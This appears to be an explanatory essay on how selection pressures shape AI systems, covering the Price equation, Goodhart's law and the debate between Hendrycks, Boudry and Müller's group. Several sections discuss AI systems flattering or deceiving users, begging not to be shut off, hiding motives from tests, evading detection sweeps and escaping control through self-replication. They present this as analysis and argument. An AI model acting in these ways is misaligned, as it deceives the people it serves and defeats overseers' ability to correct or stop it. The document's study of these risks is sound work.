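# Selection pressures on AI systems: what makes them persist and spread when technology changes faster than human generations

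## What selection on AI systems means, and why human generations are too slow to steer it

Selection is change in a population that happens because some members leave more copies or last longer than others. Charles Darwin worked out the idea for plants and animals, but it applies to anything that varies and leaves copies, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems do both quickly. A company releases versions of a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, and customers adopt some and ignore others. Within months the company builds a successor from the version that did best and withdraws the rest, while outside developers copy and modify any models they can get. If people spend more time with models that agree with them, and companies build each new model on the popular ones, models will tend to grow more agreeable over the years, whether or not anyone intends it.

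In "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on people for their existence. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) builds a mathematical model of when this conjecture would hold. The conjecture is pressing now because buyers, users, developers, regulators and, increasingly, other AI systems decide which models last, and what they choose or approve may differ from what is good for people.

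A selection pressure is any feature of the environment that makes one trait lead to more copying or longer survival than another. A variant's fitness is the expected number of copies or successors it leaves in the next cycle, or the share of use or computing power it holds in that cycle. A lineage is a line of AI systems that inherit weights, training methods, prompts or policies from one another. In the breeder scenario, also called domestication, humans set the criteria for success and control the copying. The ecosystem scenario, also called going feral, has no central control over copying, and whatever spreads best becomes common.

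### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) gives perhaps the most cited summary of Darwin's argument. A population will change while three conditions hold: its individuals differ (variation), those that differ survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation), and parents and offspring resemble one another in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

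Lewontin stressed that this requires few assumptions. He did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he counted cultural transmission as well as genes. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. Selection also acts in a booming AI market, where every model may gain users each month while the mix still shifts towards those that gain fastest.

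Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, corrected the wording of the third condition. Fitness itself need not be heritable, so long as the trait is. Suppose tall people have more children in one generation and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many children people have. This matters for AI because customers' tastes can change within a year. A habit that sold well in one cycle will be more common in the next, even if customers no longer care about it. Godfrey-Smith also noted that resemblance need only be comparative, so a heavily retrained successor still counts as an heir if it resembles its predecessor more than it resembles a model picked at random.

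Several kinds of thing in the AI industry meet the conditions at once, with very different fidelity of copying.

| What spreads | What varies | How the next cycle inherits it | What makes some spread more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour) | Accuracy, tone, readiness to refuse | Exact copying, further training, or training a new model on the old one's outputs | Deployment, downloads, paying users |
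| Prompts (standing instructions to a model) | Wording, persona, rules | People and programs copy and edit the text | Reuse by other developers |
| Training recipes | Choice of data, methods, what earns a reward | Staff carry them to the next model; rivals imitate them | Test results, cost, sales of the resulting models |
| Firms | Products, policies, pace of release | Continuity of staff and routine; imitation | Revenue, investment, permission to operate |

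Copies of a model's weights are exact, unlike copies of genes, so variation in weights comes mostly from further training. At the other extreme, firms rarely have offspring in any clear sense, and they pass on their traits largely through habit and imitation.

What counts as one individual is partly a choice. Lo and Zhao define an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a product running on ten times as many machines makes up ten times as much of the population. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a section of an AI safety textbook, instead counts models and behaviours, and observes that people will copy the more "useful-seeming" ones more. "Seeming" matters here because customers can select only on what they can see.

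### Being copied and merely lasting

Copying and survival both change a population, but their long-run effects differ. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population of two types, A and B, in which disease kills the Bs faster and nobody reproduces, so the proportion of As rises. Some standard definitions count this as natural selection because survival is part of fitness, while others exclude it because there are no offspring. He mostly excludes it, because he considers culling part of natural selection but not enough on its own.

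In *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) look at the wider class of things that last without leaving descendants, such as minerals and some microbial communities. Durable arrangements accumulate there too, because reshuffling keeps producing new arrangements and the fragile ones fall apart. But where persistence isn't tied to growth and reproduction, no line of descent carries the gains of one round into the next, which limits how far improvement can build up.

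Selection as defined above covers keeping systems as well as copying them, but only copying with modification explains how a trait could go far beyond its starting range. Suppose a hospital group buys ten diagnostic models and over five years drops the eight that its doctors complain about. The remaining two are better than the average of the ten, but neither has improved since the hospital bought it. If the vendor then trains ten successors from those two and the hospital chooses again, quality, or whatever trait the doctors were responding to, can exceed that of any model in the original set. Similarly, an old model persists if a bank keeps running it because replacement would cost too much, but it becomes an ancestor only when somebody builds a later system from it.

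### Selection, learning and design

Suppose chatbots flatter their users more this year than last. This could be selection, where users abandoned the blunt chatbots and the mix changed, though no individual model did. It could be learning, where each company's training rewarded answers that raters liked and every model drifted in the same direction. Or it could be design, where a product manager deliberately wrote an instruction to be warm and encouraging. The remedy depends on the cause. Rewriting the instruction will do little if customers keep leaving for a more flattering rival.

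The boundary between the first two is thinner than it looks. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that natural selection, Bayesian updating and the gradient methods that train neural networks all fit one formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

θ stands for the traits or parameters that change. The force f is typically the slope of performance, which gives the direction in which a small change helps most. The metric M rescales the step, b collects momentum and other biases, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection, M is the covariance of traits across the population, so a population cannot move in a direction in which it lacks variation. Training a single model involves no population, so another measure of curvature replaces the covariance. Frank says the formula is a way of partitioning change, not an empirical hypothesis. On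 this view, selection differs from learning in that it shifts the frequencies of different variants rather than updating one set of numbers.

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a companion to their paper on coexistence, Lo and Zhao (2026) model three populations facing the same environmental change. The first adapts by selection alone, which can only spread behaviour that some members already have, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the right behaviour starts out rare. In the second, members learn and pass on what they learned, so the speed of adaptation no longer depends on how common the right behaviour was at the start. In the third, members also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, the third population adapts fastest and the first slowest. Extra variants help most on easy problems, while on hard ones the gain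 approaches a ceiling.

Real AI development mixes all of this, and selection may still explain part of the result where engineers choose most of the changes. Godfrey-Smith, writing about selection in general, argues that it can act on variation that somebody has directed, even if that variation is already adaptive, though it then explains less of the result than it would if the variation were random. He also does not treat the distinction between natural and artificial selection as theoretically important. We therefore need evidence to tell how much of a given trend came from choosing among systems and how much from altering them.

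### The Price equation

There is an exact way of splitting the two. George Price, a chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, derived the equation that now carries his name, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, sets out what it means. For a trait z and fitness w:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The bars mark averages over the population, and Δz (without a bar) is the difference between a system and its successor. The change in a trait's average equals the covariance between fitness and the trait, plus the fitness-weighted average change from each system to its successor, with both parts divided by mean fitness. Gardner calls the first part selection and the second transmission. He scales fitness to average one, so the divisor drops out. When learning and design alter successors, their effects are part of transmission.

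In a hypothetical example, three models have equal shares of use and flatter the user in 20%, 30% and 40% of their answers. Users like flattery, so the models' fitness is 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, respectively.

| Model | Flattering answers | Fitness | Share before | Share after one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.8 | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| B | 30% | 1.0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| C | 40% | 1.2 | 33.3% | 40.0% |

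Mean fitness is 1. The covariance is the average of (−10 × −0.2), 0 and (10 × 0.2), which is about 1.3, so selection raises average flattery from 30% to about 31.3% in one cycle, even though no model has changed. If the developers notice and retrain every successor to flatter 2 percentage points less, the transmission part is −2 and the average falls to about 29.3%. The selection pressure towards flattery is still as strong as before, though an observer who saw only the fall might conclude that the market had turned against it.

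Because corrections are weighted by fitness, correcting a less popular model lowers the average less. If the developers correct only model C, whose successor will hold 40% of use, they must take 5 points off that successor to get the same 2-point effect. Taking 5 points off model A's successor instead lowers the average by about 1.3 points, just enough to cancel selection.

Gardner rewrites the selection part as the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait. In the example, each extra point of flattery adds 0.02 to fitness and the variance is about 67, which gives 1.3 again. Selection stops if either factor is zero. If every model on the market flattered equally often, for instance, the variance in flattery would be zero and users' choices could not select for it. The slope can be positive even if users are choosing warmth rather than flattery. Flattery would then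 be a correlated trait, one that rises only because it is linked to the trait under selection.

Critics have called the equation vacuous, like a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing by itself, because it follows from definitions, but he argues that it is useful because it defines selection for any case. For AI, it works as an accounting rule. The fitness values in the example are assumptions, and someone has to measure the real ones.

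### Up to 120 AI generations in one human generation

An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao estimate takes about three months to a year. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, so roughly 25 to 120 AI generations pass in one human generation.

Small advantages compound over so many cycles. If one variant is 10% fitter than its rival in every cycle, the ratio of its share to the rival's grows by a factor of 1.1 each time, or by about 11 over 25 cycles and about 93,000 over 120. A variant that starts with 1% of use against a rival's 99% ends with about 10% after 25 cycles and 99.9% after 120. Over the same single human generation, a gene whose carriers had 10% more children would go from 1% of the population to 1.1%.

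Human genes therefore cannot change fast enough to steer AI. They could steer it only if people whose inherited dispositions led them to choose better systems had more children as a result. Even if that effect were strong, human genes would go through only one round of selection while AI systems went through dozens.

A shorter cycle is itself an advantage. Godfrey-Smith describes two types that both split into two offspring, one type every day and the other every second day. Individuals of both types have the same number of offspring, but the first type grows by a factor of 2 per day and the second by about 1.4. Likewise, a lineage that gains 10% on its rivals with each release gains 46% a year if it releases four times a year, but only 10% if it releases annually.

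Even with short cycles, some traits may take longer than a human lifetime to spread. Lo and Zhao show that a rare variant needs, on average, at least log(1/z₀) divided by its growth advantage to overtake another, where z₀ is its starting size relative to the other. A variant that starts at 1 to 99 needs about 48 cycles if its advantage is 10% per cycle, and about 460 cycles, or between 4 and 18 human generations, if its advantage is 1%. In their simulations of AI populations after human control ends, the median time to settle near the long-run mix was 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations at 50 cycles each. Traits that customers notice every day may well reach their limit in a decade, but the direction of selection on a trait that matters only in rare failures could take centuries to become visible.

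### How fast culture changes

If human genes change too slowly to steer AI systems, a substitute selection process has to do it. This is any process other than differential human reproduction that determines what spreads, such as a market, a test or a licence. People can cancel a subscription the day a model annoys them, a hospital can change suppliers when a contract ends, and a legislature can pass a statute within a session or two. Habits, purchases and laws are all parts of culture, which can change faster than genes.

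Comparisons between the speed of cultural and biological change long rested on anecdote. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of stone points, the thickness of pots and the width of pipe stems, with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. It measured them in darwins, where one darwin is a change by a factor of about 2.72 per million years. Both kinds of rate look faster over short intervals, before reversals have had time to cancel earlier changes, so Perreault compared them at equal intervals. Over about a month, the two rates were the same. Over one year, artefacts changed at 21,989 darwins and animals at 14,707. Over 1,000 years, the rates were 348.5 and 60.85, so a typical artefact dimension shifted by about 42% and a typical animal one by about 6%. Artefacts also changed faster per generation, counting a human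 generation as 20 years.

Armand Leroi of Imperial College London and his colleagues later published a study that seemed to contradict Perreault. They found that pop songs, nineteenth-century novels, medical articles and American car models changed at about the same speed as a dozen animal populations, including Darwin's finches. Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) reported Perreault's objection that those animals breed about once a year, and that culture should be compared with a species whose generations are as long as ours. Scientific American added that biologists had studied these particular animals because they hoped to observe evolution as it happened, so their rates of change are near the upper limit for organisms. Leroi agreed with Perreault that even the slowest of the cultural objects he measured change faster than human biology. He also said that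 computers, which he had left out for lack of data, would almost certainly prove to change very fast.

Leroi found that songs and cars vary a good deal from year to year around an average that changes slowly, perhaps because people like a moderate amount of novelty. If taste evolves only as fast as finches or moths do, it might keep up with yearly AI generations but fall behind quarterly ones. But consumer choice seems to be getting faster. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, found that number-one albums used to take more than a month to reach the top, while albums now either enter the chart at number one or never get there. The number of chart-topping albums rose from about a dozen a year to about 40.

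Perreault's data cover physical dimensions of technologies, and he left open whether his findings extend to social norms, institutions or political structures. Legislatures can clearly act within a few AI generations, but none of this evidence covers laws, so it doesn't show how often they do.

### A target without a goal

The optimisation target of a selection process is the property that the process increases over time, whether or not anyone chose it. A sieve with two-millimetre holes leaves a heap of stones wider than two millimetres without having any goal. In the example above, the target is flattery, which increased by 1.3 points in the first cycle, though no user intended to make the systems more flattering and no developer planned to sell flattering ones. *The purpose of adaptation* explains that natural selection similarly leads organisms to look as if their purpose were to maximise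 fitness, though they do not achieve this perfectly.

Gardner uses "target" to mean the fitness whose covariance with a trait drives the change. The optimisation target is a property that grows, and it can be measured whether the process copies winners or withdraws losers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* records the complaint that selection mostly eliminates, so it is misleading to call whatever survives a target. That complaint has some force where "target" means the survivors themselves. Because selection has no goal, there is no planner to persuade, and changing the outcome means changing which traits are associated with being copied.

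It is hard to select AI systems for the qualities we want, because selectors rarely observe those qualities directly. They use a proxy instead, such as a user's rating or a test score. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that strong enough selection on a proxy makes it diverge from what it was meant to measure. Suppose a model's rating is the sum of its helpfulness and everything else that pleases a rater, and the two parts vary independently, following bell curves of equal width. Models rated 10 points above average will then be about 5 points more helpful than average, and models rated 20 points above will be about 10 points more helpful. The gap between rating and helpfulness has doubled, though helpfulness is still rising. Helpfulness stalls or falls when the other part is easier to increase, or when the two conflict, as when a model gets a better rating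 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis.

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao prove that when a system directs its own improvement and its evaluator has the wrong target, measured performance keeps improving while behaviour converges on the wrong point. Generating more variants only speeds up that convergence. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, though this may be slow. But this selection favours whatever makes a lineage grow, so it helps people only as far as growth depends on helping them.

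Shorter AI generations make a rating scheme fail sooner. If a scheme stops measuring what it was meant to measure after 25 rounds of selection, it would last 25 years with a new model every year, but only a little over six years with a new model every quarter.

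## Arguments about whether competition favours selfish AI systems

AI systems can spread by serving people or by exploiting them. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and among armed forces will eventually favour exploitation. Philosophers and evolutionary biologists who have since discussed the argument mostly accept that selection acts on AI systems, but disagree about what it selects for.

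### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish systems

Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that, if both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

He thinks that AI easily meets Lewontin's conditions. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so developers will build many kinds of system. Successors resemble their predecessors, because even a model trained from scratch reuses the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. And some systems attract more use and imitation than others. This is an empirical claim that would be false if one system served the whole world, or if a system's traits had no bearing on its success, but it is hard to deny. Meeting the conditions shows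 only that selection occurs, not how strong it is or which traits it favours.

Hendrycks argues that competition makes the selection pressure strong. He imagines companies handing more and more decisions to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Managers drop the human checks that rarely catch anything. Later they give the agents open-ended goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, and any company that refuses falls behind. Some companies also loosen the rules by telling an agent not to get caught breaking the law, rather than not to break it. An agent under the looser rule can do everything that an agent under the stricter rule can and more, so he expects it to win.

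Whether an agent that breaks rules for profit outcompetes one that always obeys them depends on enforcement. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company $1 million if nobody notices, and the chance of detection is 10%. The expected gain is $900,000, so the fine must exceed $9 million to make the offence unprofitable. An agent that takes the fine into account will obey the law wherever the fine is high enough, so it will do no worse than the strict agent if nobody can tell the two apart. If customers, insurers or courts can tell them apart and prefer the strict one, the less strict agent's owner will lose business. Hendrycks's claim would fail in any market where agents under strict, verifiable limits gained share from equally capable agents without them.

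Hendrycks expects strong competition to favour AI systems that automate human roles, deceive people and gain power. Competition can favour these traits even if the systems don't want anything. A cheap agent replaces a worker who costs more. An agent that only appears useful sells as well as a useful one if buyers can't tell the difference, and a developer who rewards answers that people believe to be true will also reward falsehoods that people believe. A system that runs half of a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than one that runs none of them, so more of the systems that companies depend on stay in use. An agent with more money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it and copy it.

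Hendrycks also considers whether the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature would protect people. Animals return favours when they expect to need one another again, but a system far more capable than any human would gain little from our favours. Animals also help their relatives, who carry copies of the same genes. A gene for helping usually spreads if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds what the helper loses. AI systems are closely related to one another and hardly at all to us, so he expects kinship to make them favour one another. Groups whose members cooperate can beat groups whose members don't, but a group of AI systems would do better without humans once humans had nothing to contribute. He also doesn't trust intelligence to make AI systems moral, because reason would have to be able to discover moral truths, those truths would have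 to be good for humans, and the systems would have to act on them.

These replies concern systems much more capable than people. Today's systems depend on people to supply their electricity and hardware and to be their customers, so they still benefit from returning our favours. We therefore can't use today's systems to test what happens when that dependence ends.

### Selfishness without intent

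Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour need not be deliberate, as when the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. By this definition, an AI system behaves selfishly when it automates a job and leaves someone unemployed, when it begs its owner not to turn it off and the owner relents, or when it helps engineers build a successor that people find harder to interpret. A system may also spread faster by giving resources to its offspring, so selfishness doesn't always mean self-preservation or hoarding power.

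If "selfish" means spreading one's own information, part of the argument is true by definition, because whatever selection favours does this. A cocker spaniel does it by having floppy ears. People need to know whether the spreading harms them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, includes that harm in its definition of selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. Under this definition, the claim that selection favours selfish systems means that harming people helps AI systems spread. That is an empirical claim, and it would be wrong if the systems that did more harm lost users, licences or funding as a result.

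In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) define selfishness more narrowly, calling an AI agent selfish to the extent that its own continued existence is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Systems that aren't selfish in this sense can still do a lot of harm. For example, a chatbot that flatters a patient out of seeing a doctor may have no goals of its own. Ramsey and Tao, in a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, deny that selfishness is the source of the danger. Hendrycks's own examples give that view some support, because the worker's loss is the same whether or not we call the system selfish. Systems that harm people could keep spreading even if researchers looked for selfish drives and found none.

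### Whether competition wears safety away

Hendrycks argues that competition is already eroding safety, and cites the history of AI as evidence. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect, and its components did separate jobs. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was more versatile but harder to understand. Large language models then gained abilities that their developers had not planned, some of them dangerous. Hendrycks argues that developers gave up transparency for performance at each step.

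That history shows that developers preferred performance, not that they preferred systems that harm people. Transparency may have declined as a correlated trait, because it came with an older and weaker technique.

Boudry and Friederich respond with examples of technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics predicted that a race to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. In both industries, some mix of customers, regulators and courts penalised unsafe companies.

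They admit that AI may be harder to regulate. A general-purpose system can fail in far more ways than a reactor, and engineers understand aeroplanes much better than neural networks. How visible a failure is probably matters too. A plane crash is sudden and public, and investigators can usually trace it to an airline or a manufacturer. If a tutoring program slowly leaves pupils unable to write without it, parents have no accident record to compare. We should therefore expect competition to reduce sudden, traceable failures sooner than slow, diffuse ones. Comparing the two kinds of failure across successive models would test this.

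The economist Tyler Cowen argued in March 2026 that consumers select for usefulness and sycophancy, while militaries select for obedience. His view of consumers is close to that of Hendrycks, who also expects sycophancy and treats it as a way of looking useful. They disagree about militaries, because Hendrycks expects national rivalry to favour deceptive and power-seeking agents. A general has obvious reasons to reject a weapon that deceives its commander. But obedience protects only the side that gives the orders, and an enemy's fast weapons may push a commander to let his own weapons act before he can check them. Procurement records would be good evidence. They would support Cowen if armed forces turned down faster or more lethal systems because those systems sometimes ignore orders, and Hendrycks if armed forces accepted some disobedience in exchange for speed.

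### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could meet Lewontin's conditions, but they regard these as a bare minimum for natural selection. They rely on the framework in Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. Each evolving population occupies a point in an abstract "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely it resembles the clearest cases in nature. Many populations resemble these cases only partly. For example, an empire can outcompete its neighbours and grow without having definite offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating.

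The table gives the dimensions that Boudry and Friederich discuss, with a rough reading of where AI development falls on each.

| Dimension | Clearest cases in nature | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of copying | High, with occasional errors | Exact copies of weights; variation comes mostly from retraining |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Small changes in a trait make small differences to fitness | Unclear |
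| Source of success | The individual's own traits | Traits, but also price, marketing and control of platforms |
| Specialisation of reproduction | Only certain cells, such as eggs and sperm, leave descendants | Developers build successors; copies in use usually leave none |
| Route of inheritance | From one or two parents | From predecessors, rivals and much older models |
| Size of steps | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
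| Foresight | None | People choose with aims in mind |

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension, and it affects both variation and selection. Engineers who partly understand a system can predict which changes will help, so they needn't try changes at random. They also decide which versions to keep, and this matters more, because they can get the results they want this way even if the variation is random. A selector with foresight can reject a trait that is useful now because of what it would lead to later, while blind selection keeps whatever happens to survive.

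The two philosophers accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions, using the minimal definition to show that AI systems undergo natural selection and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Hendrycks had explained in an appendix why he ignores the distinction between artificial and natural selection. He argues that people under competitive pressure choose what keeps them competitive, even when they would ideally choose something else, so he counts nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. He adds that anyone who thinks natural selection is negligible must show either that it won't occur or that it will be weak because adaptation will be slow, there will be few different agents, and competition will be slight.

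Hendrycks is right that competitive pressure may leave people little real choice about which AI systems to use, but pressure alone doesn't make those systems selfish. An airline that loses passengers after every accident is under pressure to be safe. His conclusion would fail if selection for docility were strong, just as it would if selection for selfishness were weak. So his argument depends largely on how much competition changes people's choices. One could measure this by asking buyers which AI system they would want if every rival had to use the same one, then seeing what they buy when rivals are free to choose.

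### Dogs, cattle and AI systems

Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are in much the same position as domesticated dogs. Dog breeding met Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed dogs that threatened people or stopped them from breeding. People likewise decide which AI systems to build and release. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build a successor to GPT-4, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and reproduced. Since people will try to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or a desire to dominate, such traits should put a system at a disadvantage.

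A domesticated system is not necessarily safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs as well as lapdogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. The analogy is therefore reassuring only if the people doing the selecting want docile systems and can recognise them, and we can investigate both conditions. The reassurance would fail if buyers kept choosing systems that exploited them, or if systems that only looked docile kept passing inspection.

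An intelligent system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, because a system that hides selfish motives must already have them. They say natural selection could produce such deception only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and developers never noticed and selected against it. Their objection is weaker than they suggest, because selection always needs existing variation, and that variation needn't include a hidden plan. If two models behave equally well in tests but one behaves worse elsewhere, for whatever reason, selecting on test results can't remove the difference, and the worse behaviour will spread if it also attracts users.

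Boudry and Friederich concede that blind selection could take over if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied. They would expect many generations of competition for computing time and money to produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off, much as Hendrycks fears. They can't rule out that somebody will start such a contest, deliberately or by accident.

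They doubt, however, that a superintelligent system would leave its own evolution to chance, since it could plan its improvements. Such planning would end blind selection, but the system, rather than people, would then choose its traits.

### Selecting for intelligence

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, took a less reassuring view of breeding in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They distinguish breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios, much as Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated from feral AI. They argue that in ecosystem scenarios, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Their examples include Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and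 processing time.

They also think that breeders can lose control without releasing anything. Farmers select cattle for milk and plants for bigger fruit, and these traits don't help the cattle or plants escape the farmer's control. AI developers select for intelligence, which is what lets people control cattle. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control, but selecting for intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and more likely to escape.

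In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have been selecting them for playing strength for decades, and they now play far better than grandmasters but have not become harder to control. He argues that a wish to escape has to come either from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs show that people can select for a narrow skill without losing control. But a chess program can't write other programs or persuade its operator to do anything, and general-purpose systems are valuable partly because they can do both. The link between intelligence and loss of control therefore has to be tested on general systems. If successive models become more capable and remain just as easy to interrupt and correct, including in situations they can't recognise as tests, that link is weaker than Müller and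 colleagues suppose.

Their warning also applies to AI systems that are not very intelligent, because a simple thing can manipulate a far more complex one, as the rabies virus does with mammals. AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert some that people need.

### Antibiotics and the inheritance of acquired traits

Widespread use of an antibiotic favours bacteria that resist it. Müller and colleagues expect any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI systems to have the same effect, selecting most strongly for whatever helps them escape control. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of a program are running. A detector can't find 100 of them, but each sweep removes 99% of the others. Those 100 make up about 1% of the survivors after one sweep, half after two, and about 99% after three. The proportions stay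 the same if the survivors multiply between sweeps, as long as both kinds multiply equally fast.

The analogy with antibiotic resistance applies to AI only if copies differ in how well they evade removal and pass that difference on. If every copy were detectable and copying were exact, sweeps that each removed 99% of copies would cut a million to 10,000, then to 100, then to one, unless the survivors multiplied in between. Today's self-copying programs don't necessarily have such inherited differences, but researchers can check whether a given one does.

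AI systems may also inherit acquired traits, which animals can't. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built at the forge, but a developer can copy what a model has learned by copying its weights, and an agent can leave notes or code for its successors. Biologists call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian. Useful changes can then come from deliberate redesign instead of chance mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model could predict which functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find code for them, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. *Instrumental succession* (2026) applies the Lamarckian comparison to training on human text, which builds people's habits of communication into a model in proportion to how often they appear.

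Boudry and Friederich call AI evolution less Darwinian because it involves borrowing across lineages and deliberate redesign. Müller and colleagues find these features alarming because they could make AI evolve much faster than organisms do. Both can be right, since a process can look less like natural selection and still change a population faster. We therefore can't judge how dangerous AI evolution is just from how Darwinian it is. We also need to know which traits are spreading and whether anyone can stop them.

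### The exchange in PNAS

In his July 2026 letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral", Boudry condenses the arguments of his essay and says that Müller and colleagues overstate how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. He still takes the underlying worry seriously, as the magazine version of the essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), shows. He considers Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures, and thinks that debates about AI neglect it.

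One dispute is about what happens when nobody is in overall charge. Anyone can copy and modify an openly released model, so Müller and colleagues compare this part of the industry to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that no central authority bred dogs or medieval crops either. Thousands of people did, often unconsciously, and because they wanted different things, their animals and plants did not converge on one type. He says that when people select AI systems to be addictive or to attack, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes.

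This settles who is to blame, but the harm to a smoker with lung cancer is the same whether or not anyone designed the cigarette. The people who select AI systems push them in different directions only if their preferences differ. If most users enjoy flattery, their thousands of independent choices create a strong selection pressure for it.

Boudry also doubts that feral AI would be a catastrophe. Malware has been spreading for decades, and defenders have generally caught up with each new virus long before it reached every computer. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He expects a similar arms race, with obedient AI systems hunting down the feral ones. But Boudry and Friederich themselves say that most computer viruses do not mutate. Hackers usually have to write the improvements, so new strains mostly appear only as fast as people can program them. A program that produced its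 own improvements could be much harder to keep up with, and if new variants appeared faster than defenders could respond, the history of malware would no longer be a good guide. A parasite can also do terrible harm to a population that survives it, so avoiding extinction does not rule out a catastrophe.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue from the precautionary principle that regulators should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, and some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. They also argue that breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, as a farmer judges a cow, and that such tests can miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of finding no such failure. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit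 instructions. They don't call this evolution, but they think it makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that precaution can also harm people, because opposition to nuclear power prolonged the burning of fossil fuels and the deaths from their pollution. He also argues that breeders have always judged by outward traits, and bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics. The point about dogs is fair, but a missed defect does less harm in a dog than in an AI system, because a dog can bite only a limited number of people.

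He also denies that today's language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth's false markings evolved because they helped its genes to spread, whereas he says that fooling people has no effect on a deployed model's future spread.

This last claim is too strong, because pleasant falsehoods can spread the same way flattery does, when developers build on popular models. Boudry relies on a similar loop when he says that deception reduces a model's fitness because laboratories retrain models that seem to deceive. That loop exists, but it is unclear whether developers catch deception more often than users reward it.

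Boudry's explanation of apparent deception also weakens his case on timing. He says that models imitate deceit because they learned from text by people, who sometimes deceive. If so, selection only has to make an existing habit more common, which can happen within a few dozen cycles, whereas building the habit from nothing might take thousands of generations. But if models don't already have a coherent drive for self-preservation, selection would have to build it, and his long timescale is then more plausible.

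Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to stay under central human control. Despite his disagreements with them, Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

### Signs that an AI system has become a lineage

Another PNAS letter from that month suggests how to tell whether an ecosystem scenario is beginning. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would examine the whole system around a model, including its memory and tools, for five properties:

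- It can start new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in a form that later versions inherit.
- It can vary them, for instance by rewriting its instructions or retraining itself.
- Something makes certain versions last longer or spread further, such as rewards, test scores, sales or success in evading removal.
- It has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud servers, robots or the like.

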